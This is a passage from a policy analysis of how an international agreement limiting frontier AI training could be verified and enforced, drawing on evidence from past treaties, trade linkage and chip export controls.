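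Lowering the threshold helps only while inspectors can still find the smaller sites. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The parties would need an identical list of approved techniques, and officials would have to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Checking what they work on would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and a government's compliance would be harder to prove.

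If each party revised the threshold for itself, the numbers would soon diverge. The MIRI draft has an international technical body make the revisions. Its director-general could change a threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so either could block a lasting change if it benefited from the old threshold.

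Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party. The United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on AI. They might accept a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule unless both agree to stop it, so that neither could keep an outdated number in place alone. National laws would then have to refer to the treaty's current figure instead of copying the original one.

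### How a pause becomes harder to enforce

Growth in computing power causes a separate problem, even if algorithms stop improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development but keep building data centres. One starts six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly breaks the agreement, it advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's existing knowledge. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year.

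At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if the leader made no further progress. After one year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it would have more chips to use if it cheated. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect a breach and respond, even though the capability gap has not changed.

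Gan then works out when monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, and 1 if it is, because the race resumes. If the probability of being caught in time is *P*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*P*, which is less than 2.5 once *P* exceeds about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping *P* at that level requires more intensive inspections, which cost more. Neither country will spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing.

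With Gan's figures, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement is sustainable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
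| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never sustainable |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a published scenario. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waits until the planned end of a 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced stage before the cheat does. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for military advantage.

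A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard for preventing a catastrophe. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperation.

The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If the parties keep adding chips during a pause, each can break out faster. The MIRI draft could slow this, because it lets the executive council limit annual AI chip production. The problem is worse given Koopmanschap and Barten's result, since the leader can't respond to a hidden site it never finds.

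### Could anyone verify China's compliance?

Other countries could probably verify China's compliance with a high ceiling on training if China admitted inspectors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected that nobody could verify whether China was complying with an agreement, but inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, rerun parts of declared training runs and confirm that other chips were switched off. A secret run above 10^26 FLOP would need either a large site, which satellites would probably find, or many months, during which someone might report it.

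He has a much stronger case against a ceiling as low as MIRI's, which a hidden site of 1,000 H100s could exceed in a month. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million chips to China that it could not trace to a particular company, and even a small fraction of those would be enough. China's own chip industry is also growing, so tracking exports from foreign manufacturers would miss some new chips. The United States could hide a site of that size too, so China would have the same difficulty verifying American compliance.

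How certain a government needs to be of detecting cheating depends on what it fears losing. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough because successful cheating is worth only slightly more than cooperation. If successful cheating were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the chance would have to be 83%. A government that expects a secret lead to decide the balance of power could therefore reasonably reject monitoring that would be adequate if less were at stake.

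Sacks's objection is weakest against an agreement that begins with large, declared data centres. The United States and China could start by registering sites above 10,000 H100s and allowing inspections there, and lower the threshold only as detection improved. Scher and colleagues consider a similar sequence, starting with sites above 100,000 chips, but warn that it would give states more opportunity to hide smaller sites. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

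## Has trade linkage made earlier treaties work?

Trade linkage has brought states into treaties and made them change their laws, but the evidence that it achieved the treaties' aims is weaker. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the strongest example, though it also offered poorer members money and dealt with chemicals that industry could replace. In aviation, shipping and finance, governments with large markets have used market access to discipline smaller states. None of these regimes has made a great power give up something it badly wanted.

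### What 224 studies of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is based on a search for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. The search found 224 studies, of which 82 were sound and detailed enough to combine statistically. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the search covered about 24,000 records and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

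The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare them. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If one treaty cut tariffs by 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2, and another cut child labour by 1 point with a standard error of 0.5, both have a Z-statistic of 2. Researchers conventionally treat a value above 1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance. A Z-statistic therefore shows how strong the evidence for an effect is, but not how much good the treaty did.

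Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. However, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, acknowledges that researchers may not have studied some of these treaties rigorously enough to detect a benefit.

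Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, which lets a court, committee or other authority impose a specific sanction, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results, which is a problem for the managerial school because it relies heavily on openness. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

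Trager and colleagues cite this research as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But Hoffman and his co-authors grouped treaties by subject, so their result applies to treaties whose purpose was trade or finance, not to treaties on other subjects that use trade as a penalty. Exporters gain from a tariff agreement and will complain if another country breaks it, whereas an agreement that restricts AI developers might have no comparable lobby.

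The synthesis also found larger effects when studies measured them from a treaty's signature than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties they had already decided to comply with.

### The selection problem

States choose which treaties to join and whether to accept sanctions in them, so comparing treaties with and without sanctions can overstate the effect of sanctions. Suppose ten states that already intend to cut pollution sign a treaty with sanctions, and ten that do not intend to sign a treaty without them. If nine states in the first group and two in the second cut pollution, sanctions will seem to have raised compliance from 20% to 90%, even if they had no effect.

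A simple comparison of treaties with and without sanctions could also understate what the sanctions achieve, because negotiators may add sanctions to the treaties that countries are most tempted to break. In one set of environmental agreements, those that required deeper cooperation tended to have more enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein estimated 13 points after adjusting for the likelihood that countries accept the article because they already mean to comply.

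Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that selection explained little of the difference. They found that von Stein's correction for selection reduced her model's estimate from 13.7 points to 9.8 in the first year after a country's last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. Most of the gap between the original estimates came from other choices, such as how each study modelled the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins compared countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, they found an effect close to the original 27 points.

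That comparison corrects only for differences that researchers can observe, so a hidden intention to comply might still explain part of the result. Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may join because it means to comply, later face an unforeseen temptation to break the treaty, and resist because a breach would damage its reputation.

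The most useful evidence on trade linkage therefore comes from states that changed their behaviour after losing access to a market or expecting to lose it. The main regimes differ in what a state can lose and who takes it away.

| Regime | Rules | What a state can lose | Who withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Same limits, with later dates for developing countries | Trade in the controlled chemicals and products containing them | All parties |
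| TRIPS | Shared minimum, free choice of legal method | World Trade Organization (WTO) membership, or tariff concessions after a lost dispute | WTO members |
| Aviation standards | Shared minimum, with declared exceptions | Airline routes | Individual governments |
| Shipping standards | Largely the same technical rules for all ships | Use of ports | Individual port authorities |
| Financial Action Task Force | Common recommendations, different legal routes | Easy access to foreign finance | Governments and private banks |
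| Paris Agreement | Each state's own target | Nothing | Nobody |

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties stopped buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. They also listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. According to Brack, who studied the trade provisions, parties that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year. A manufacturer could not escape the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty, because it would lose most of its export markets.

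The parties also considered restricting goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards, for example, and a customs officer could not tell a board cleaned that way from any other.

The penalty depended on conduct as well as membership. Article 4 of the protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), let a non-party keep trading if the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and it had submitted data to show this. A party that had not accepted the controls on a substance counted as a non-party for that substance. A country that joined and accepted only the easier controls therefore did not protect its trade in the substances covered by the harder ones.

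Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of these rules. Some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join, while others thought it was to stop factories from moving and that wider membership was a side effect.

The protocol began with 46 ratifications and had universal membership by 2009, according to *An International Climate Success Story*, a blog post by the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigns for climate policy. The parties have since phased out nearly all the chemicals it controls. But the trade restrictions were not the only cause. The United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to a history of the treaty by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Producers were also developing substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

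Downs and colleagues use the protocol as an example of a shallow treaty. They point out that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and cite research suggesting that the treaty mainly formalised reductions polluters were already willing to make. This is a strong objection to crediting trade penalties with the early cuts. It is weaker for the later amendments, which added more chemicals and brought the deadlines forward.

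Money also mattered. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Both had known since 1987 that non-parties would face trade restrictions, so the threat alone had not been enough. Brack's conclusion that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting members seems about right, but it does not imply that they would have worked without the fund and the substitutes.

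The treaty's parties dealt with many problems among themselves by asking questions. By the mid-1990s the non-compliance committee had asked governments to explain 16 persistent failures to report data. Four governments did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly beforehand. The protocol thus combined a penalty for outsiders with the managerial school's methods for members.

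Later trade agreements provide separate evidence that linkage had some effect. Countries that signed new regional trade agreements tended to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their Montreal targets, but provisions in those agreements to control the chemicals offset the increase. Most of the countries had already cut their use further than the protocol required, so the provisions mainly helped preserve those extra cuts.

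### TRIPS and WTO membership

TRIPS sets minimum rules on intellectual property, such as a patent term of at least 20 years from filing. Article 1.1 lets members give more protection and choose how to apply the rules within their own legal systems. A country must accept TRIPS to join the WTO, and countries outside the WTO have no right to the low tariffs that members give one another.

Members can also lose some of those benefits after they join. Downs and colleagues explain that under the earlier trade system, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and governments authorised retaliation only once. The WTO's founders changed the rule so that a ruling would take effect unless every member rejected it. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts in trade barriers without this change. The system has weakened since 2019 because a losing state can now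 stall a case by appealing to a body that has no judges.

Trade linkage probably led India to grant patents on medicines sooner than it otherwise would have, since India had defended its refusal to patent medicines themselves for decades. That refusal allowed its manufacturers to make cheap copies of foreign drugs. In 1997 the United States won a WTO case over India's failure to set up the interim filing system that TRIPS required, and India began granting patents on medicines in 2005. The shared minimum still left India room to define what deserved a patent, and Indian law refuses to patent a new form of a known drug unless the new form works better.

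Such room can leave a rule vague and hard to enforce, even under the threat of trade retaliation. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for piracy on a "commercial scale", and the United States complained that China prosecuted only the larger pirates. In 2009 a WTO panel rejected that part of the complaint because the United States had not shown what counted as a commercial scale in the Chinese markets concerned.

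The United States has also lost a case. In 2000 a panel found that American law broke TRIPS by letting many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years of European losses, but Congress never changed the law.

The United States also put pressure on governments directly. It had threatened countries with tariffs over weak patent protection before TRIPS existed, and afterwards it continued to offer market access in exchange for stronger rules. *Impacts of intellectual property provisions in trade treaties on access to medicine*, a review of research on poorer countries, notes that most had to apply TRIPS by 2000, and that most of the stricter "TRIPS-plus" rules in bilateral agreements, such as the American agreements with Jordan and Chile, date from after that year. Linkage clearly changed patent law in many countries,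 but that does not show whether the new laws led to more invention or mainly to more expensive medicines.

### Airlines and ships

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and other aviation services. The audits cover eight areas, including legislation, licensing and the correction of safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results. It does not ground airlines, and a state can depart from many of the standards if it declares the difference.

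The penalty comes from individual governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO standards and can bar the country's airlines if the regulator does not. In practice, airlines that already fly to the United States can usually continue under closer inspection, but they cannot add routes. The European Union and China have related policies.

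In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India's safety rating because the country had too few qualified inspectors. India approved 75 new inspector posts and regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and changed its civil aviation law before recovering it in September 2023. Both countries' reforms came soon after the downgrade and addressed the faults the FAA had identified, so the lost access was probably a cause. But both countries also had their own reasons to want safer aviation, and neither had to give up much beyond the cost of a better regulator.

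The effect on safety is harder to establish. Flying has become much safer around the world, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training have also improved. Trager and colleagues themselves attribute much of the improvement to the combined work of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports rather than to ICAO directly.

States compete more obviously in shipping. An owner can register a ship in almost any country that will accept it, so a country can attract owners by being lax. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, sets common technical standards and audits countries, but it cannot punish them. Ports can refuse entry to a substandard ship or detain it until the owner makes repairs. Some shipping treaties also forbid ports from treating ships from non-member countries more favourably, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship outside the treaty.

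As the oil-tanker rules showed, detention works well when an inspector can see the violation and each day in port is expensive. It affects the ship directly, even if the country of registration does nothing. A ship can also face delays for having called at a port that does not meet international security rules, which gives ports a reason to comply.

Port controls have little effect on ships that can avoid the ports that apply them. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers carrying Russian oil, some under false flags, have kept trading by using ports in countries willing to receive them. Insurers and cargo owners also demand safe ships, which partly explains the better standards on ordinary routes. Those shipping Russian oil have found ways to operate without many of these insurers and cargo owners as well.

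### Blacklists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing, is not based on a treaty. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks its members to take measures against them.

Much of the cost comes from private banks. A bank that deals with a listed country has to check payments more carefully, and may decide the business is not worth the trouble even if no government has announced a sanction. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that going on the grey list reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

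Countries have responded by changing their laws. Russia, for instance, was on the Task Force's first blacklist in 2000, passed a law against money laundering in 2001 and came off the list in 2002. The Task Force reports that satisfactory compliance across all the countries assessed rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

These percentages measure whether countries have the required laws and procedures, not how much money criminals launder, which nobody has reliably counted. The Task Force rates results separately, and those ratings are much worse. By 2022 it had rated almost every country it assessed as low or moderate at getting private firms to prevent laundering. A government can satisfy a large part of the assessment by passing a statute and setting up an office, and a country under pressure to leave a list has a strong incentive to do that first.

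The new laws also had causes other than the lists. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, and the United States put heavy pressure on foreign banks. The figure for the rise in compliance also comes from the organisation that runs the system, although it is more credible because the organisation was willing to publish the poor results.

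The same weakness could affect an AI regime that certified states. If assessors gave credit for having a licensing law, a government could pass one to keep its supply of chips and then license every proposed training run. Assessors would have to examine individual decisions, including some refusals, to find out whether the law had changed anything.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement has almost universal membership without any trade penalty. Parties must submit climate targets and report on their progress, but the treaty does not oblige them to meet the targets they choose. The committee that deals with lapses must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted new targets by the deadline of February 2025, and the rest faced no penalty.

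Global greenhouse gas emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. But under current policies, projected warming by the end of the century has fallen from more than 3°C to a little under 3°C. The agreement may have helped by making governments set targets and defend them in public, but the price of solar panels and batteries also fell steeply, partly because of Chinese industrial policy.

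Trade penalties alone may not explain the difference between Montreal and Paris, because the two treaties addressed different kinds of problem. CFCs were made by a small industry that could foresee substitutes, while fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. A treaty that required deep cuts in fossil fuels and threatened outsiders with the loss of trade might have done more than the Paris Agreement, or it might have had very few members. The ozone case is not enough to predict which. The Paris Agreement does show that near-universal membership is no evidence of a strong treaty, since governments gave up little by joining.

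### Which of these conditions does frontier AI share?

Linkage worked best where a state could not easily replace what it lost. Indian airlines had no substitute for American routes, and a grey-listed country cannot set up its own international banking system. Most countries could not easily replace advanced AI chips either. This is less true of China, which has a growing chip industry, and hardly true at all of the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

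Officials also need to be able to detect the violation, or at least the restricted item. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, and port inspectors can examine a ship's tanks. Officials could also check a shipment of chips, but a trained model is a file or an online service, and they can't tell from either how much compute was used to train it or whether anyone assessed the training run beforehand. Goods designed or made with the help of AI would be even harder to check, like the circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

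In the successful cases, states could afford to comply. India hired inspectors, and developing countries received help to replace their CFCs. A duty to assess a training run before it starts is similar, because a developer can pay for the assessment and then train the model. A low ceiling on training is different, because no payment would let a developer train a model above it and still comply. Access to approved models, or a share of the income from them, might compensate some governments as the ozone fund compensated China and India, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable model for its own armed forces.

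Aviation and shipping also had the advantage that one government could act alone. The FAA, for example, can restrict an airline without a vote at ICAO. The few governments that control the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines could also act under their own laws, but they would need to act together if buyers could switch suppliers.

The largest difference between these regimes and an agreement on frontier AI is which states have to comply. These regimes have mostly let big markets put pressure on smaller ones. The United States kept its music law after losing at the WTO. The Task Force has never put the United States on its lists, although its 2016 evaluation found serious gaps in American rules on who owns companies. With frontier AI, the United States and China are the states whose restraint matters most, and each has a market large enough to hurt anyone who tries to punish it.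 The earlier cases therefore support using linkage to bring in countries that host data centres or buy chips. They give much less reason to expect that linkage could hold the United States or China to a limit either had decided to break.

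## How would trade or chip supply enforce an AI training standard?

States could enforce a training standard by refusing to buy AI products from countries that do not apply it, or by refusing to sell them chips. Withholding chips would put more pressure on most countries, because few places can make advanced ones. But a state that loses its supply can still train on the chips it already has, and neither measure would easily restrain the United States, which controls much of the chip supply. In 2026 a US order shut off two leading AI models within hours, while China held back chips that Washington had agreed to sell it.

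### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues rely on national trade laws to enforce the certification scheme they proposed in 2023. The scheme starts with common minimum standards, which an International AI Organization would write with national regulators, companies and researchers. States would have six months after a global summit to agree on the organisation's structure, and writing the standards would be a separate task. A smaller group of states could start on its own and admit others later.

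The organisation would then certify the states whose laws and regulators met the standards. If it also kept a record of who owned AI chips, it could compare a government's list of licensed data centres with the chips that manufacturers had sold there.

A certificate affects trade only once other states write it into their laws. Under the import rule, a state would admit an AI product only if every jurisdiction in the product's AI supply chain had a certificate. Suppose a developer in uncertified state C trains a model, and a company in certified state B builds accounting software on it. The company could not lawfully sell that software in certified state A. The company would therefore have a reason to choose another model, so C's developer would lose customers in B as well as in A.

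Under the export rule, certified states would refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to C. The rule follows existing export-control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which share information about sensitive sales and discourage members from making a sale that another has refused, so that a buyer cannot simply turn to another member. A state would need a certificate to buy advanced chips, but the certificate would probably not be enough, because a supplier could still refuse for other reasons, such as military rivalry.

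### Making enforcement the default

Members might still hesitate to restrict trade with C. Suppose trade in AI products and chips is worth $50 billion a year to B with A, $40 billion with the other certified states, and $10 billion with C. If the restrictions are voluntary, B can keep the $10 billion by continuing to trade with C and leaving others to apply the pressure, and every other member can reason the same way.

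Trager and his colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, the organisation should certify only states that have written the trade restrictions into their own law. If B then kept trading with C, it would lose its own certificate and $90 billion of trade, so it would give up the $10 billion of trade with C. Ordinary sanctions take effect only if governments agree to act, whereas these restrictions would stay in force unless governments agreed to change the rules.

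The exit of a large state could undo this. If A left, B would have to restrict trade with A and C, worth $60 billion, to keep the $40 billion it earns from trade with the remaining members, so it would do better to leave too. Membership would then be worth less to the remaining states, and some of them might follow. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The scheme might then collapse or be reduced to voluntary restrictions.

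If the restrictions had been voluntary from the start, B could have kept trading with A without losing its certificate. The duty to enforce therefore helps against a small state that breaks the rules, but it increases the damage when a large state leaves. Shipping treaties contain similar duties, but no single country matters as much to shipping as the United States does to AI.

The duty also moves some of the political difficulty to the certifying body, which has to declare that a state no longer meets the standard. One option in the proposal is to reserve seats on its board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for states advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the United States and China to join, but they would also give both governments a say over their own certificates. If certificates expired unless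 auditors renewed them, the board could not protect a member by doing nothing, but a late audit could set off the cascade by accident.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He bases it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not accept international safeguards. The agreement would control only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its members would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to a state unless an International AI Agency had found that the state met its safeguards on frontier training. A state that failed the assessment could correct the problem and apply again.

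The agreement would need few active members because the chip supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chain have only one company, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects the supplier states to cooperate because they would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their safety rules and their companies. MIRI similarly argues that its much stricter treaty could work without every state if the members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access.

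Belfield would build up to the trade restriction in stages. Manufacturers would first give each chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then visit a random sample of sellers and data centres. The last recorded owner of a missing chip would be responsible for it, so each owner would have a reason to check the next buyer.

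Later chips could have security features that help locate them. A registry could send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location because the network may be congested. Members would withhold chips from states that did not meet the safeguards only after these stages.

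Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China. He argues that his agreement would still offer China more than the export controls in force when he wrote, because China could regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. This advantage depends on whether the United States would sell its best chips to a rival that complied. Other large importers of advanced chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might also object, because they could see the agreement as another division between states that are allowed to have a technology and states that are not.

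### Starting without the superpowers

Under a plan published in 2025, middle powers would form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and would press the United States and China to join. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research would trigger penalties and what those penalties would be, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

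All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily retaliate against one of them alone. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of the world's population. If the agreement grew large enough, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and neither would want to be the last one outside.

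The conditions for taking effect are based on members' output and population, which do not measure the power the coalition would need. The European Union and India together have roughly enough of both to meet the conditions. Their coalition would include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, but not Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. A minimum share of chip and equipment supply would be a better test of whether members could put pressure on anyone.

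Even with those countries, the coalition would be vulnerable. Belfield considers a related case, in which American allies withhold chips, talent and energy from a US-only AI project and build their own. He thinks this possibility might give them some bargaining power, but points out that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading chips, would run an enormous risk by refusing to supply American companies.

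The plan's supporters accept that timing matters, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is near may tolerate even complete economic isolation for a chance of winning. The coalition would have to form while the superpowers still thought they had more to lose from isolation than from restraint.

### What states can withhold

States can use trade to penalise another country by closing their markets to its AI services or by ceasing to supply it with models, computing power, chips or machines.

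| What members withhold | Who controls it | How fast it acts | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their market for AI services | Governments of large markets | Weeks to months, as customers switch | Resellers in other countries; AI inside other products |
| Access to hosted models | The developer and its home government | Hours | False accounts, resellers, copying by distillation, open-weight substitutes |
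| Cloud computing | Cloud companies, their home governments and the countries that host the data centres | Hours to days | Shell companies; providers in other countries |
| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States and Taiwan | Months to years | Smuggling, remote use of chips abroad, domestic production |
| Chip-making equipment | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Years, or sooner if suppliers stop servicing machines | Older machines, stocks of parts, domestic equipment |

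The speeds are rough estimates, except for hosted models, where the June 2026 order provides a real case. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers and answers users over the internet. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

Distillation is a way to copy some of a hosted model's abilities without stealing its weights. A developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the American AI company Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Blocking a country's access to hosted models may therefore slow its developers, in addition to inconveniencing its users.

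The fastest measures may not stop a forbidden training run. If state C is training on its own chips, it can continue after losing access to foreign models. Cutting off cloud computing would stop the run only if C were renting the computers.

Withholding chips works too slowly to stop a run that C can already carry out. Even if its suppliers had just cut it off, a state with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, twice the size of the example run, in about a month at the speed assumed for that example. Belfield argues that stockpiles lose their value quickly because each new generation of chips makes the last one uncompetitive. This is a good argument about commercial rivalry, but it is less relevant to a ceiling set at a fixed number of operations, since old chips can still perform them.

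Chip-making equipment matters most over a decade. A state without foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, which is much harder without the best machines. Supplier states that control only chips may encourage a new competitor.

The import rule has a different weakness, which is that it hurts a developer only in proportion to its foreign sales. It would put little pressure on a developer that mainly serves a large home market or relies on state funding. Losing access to a foreign market would matter more to a company in a small country than to one in China or the United States.

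### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly access to a model can end. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the directive by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not reliably sort users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

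The dispute was about safeguards on finished models, not about training. Mythos 5 is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 is a version with more safeguards, intended for general use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found what officials described as a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

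On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The pressure produced these commitments in 18 days, but they may not have changed much, since Anthropic says it had already worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

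This is strong evidence that one government can quickly withhold a hosted model, but weak evidence that doing so would change another government's policy. The US government acted against a company on its own territory. Customers in Germany or Japan lost access although their governments had broken no rule, and those governments could not restore it by changing their laws. To enforce a treaty, governments would have to penalise a particular state and tell it clearly what it must do to end the penalty.

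The order was also blunt because it went by nationality. A treaty could do less damage by using a customer's location or place of incorporation, but businesses would still struggle to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to look for the models inside internal tools, sales platforms and software that switches automatically to the latest version. A company that doesn't know which model its tools use could easily break an import rule by mistake.

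American law on this point is unsettled. The Commerce Department has regularly used similar letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security notes, but Rozenshtein identifies the June letter as the first use of export controls against access to an AI model. Sending a model's weights abroad fits the usual idea of an export, but the user of a hosted model receives only answers, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access. A government that planned to withhold models under a treaty would need a firmer legal basis than the June letter.

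The White House also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and the company delayed the full launch. A foreign government that depends on an American model could therefore lose access after an informal request, with no order to appeal.

### H200 sales to China

The United States has also changed its policy on selling AI chips to China. It restricted sales of advanced chips in 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. By late 2026, the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January.

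Exports could not reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers needed screening procedures, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States. None of these conditions concerned the safety of the models that Chinese companies would train, so developers could apply on the same terms whether or not they followed any safety standards.

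The policy therefore tested how much influence the chips gave Washington, but not whether chip sales could be tied to a training standard. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, enough for one company to complete the example run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in roughly five months. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips, had not let the H200s into the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China.

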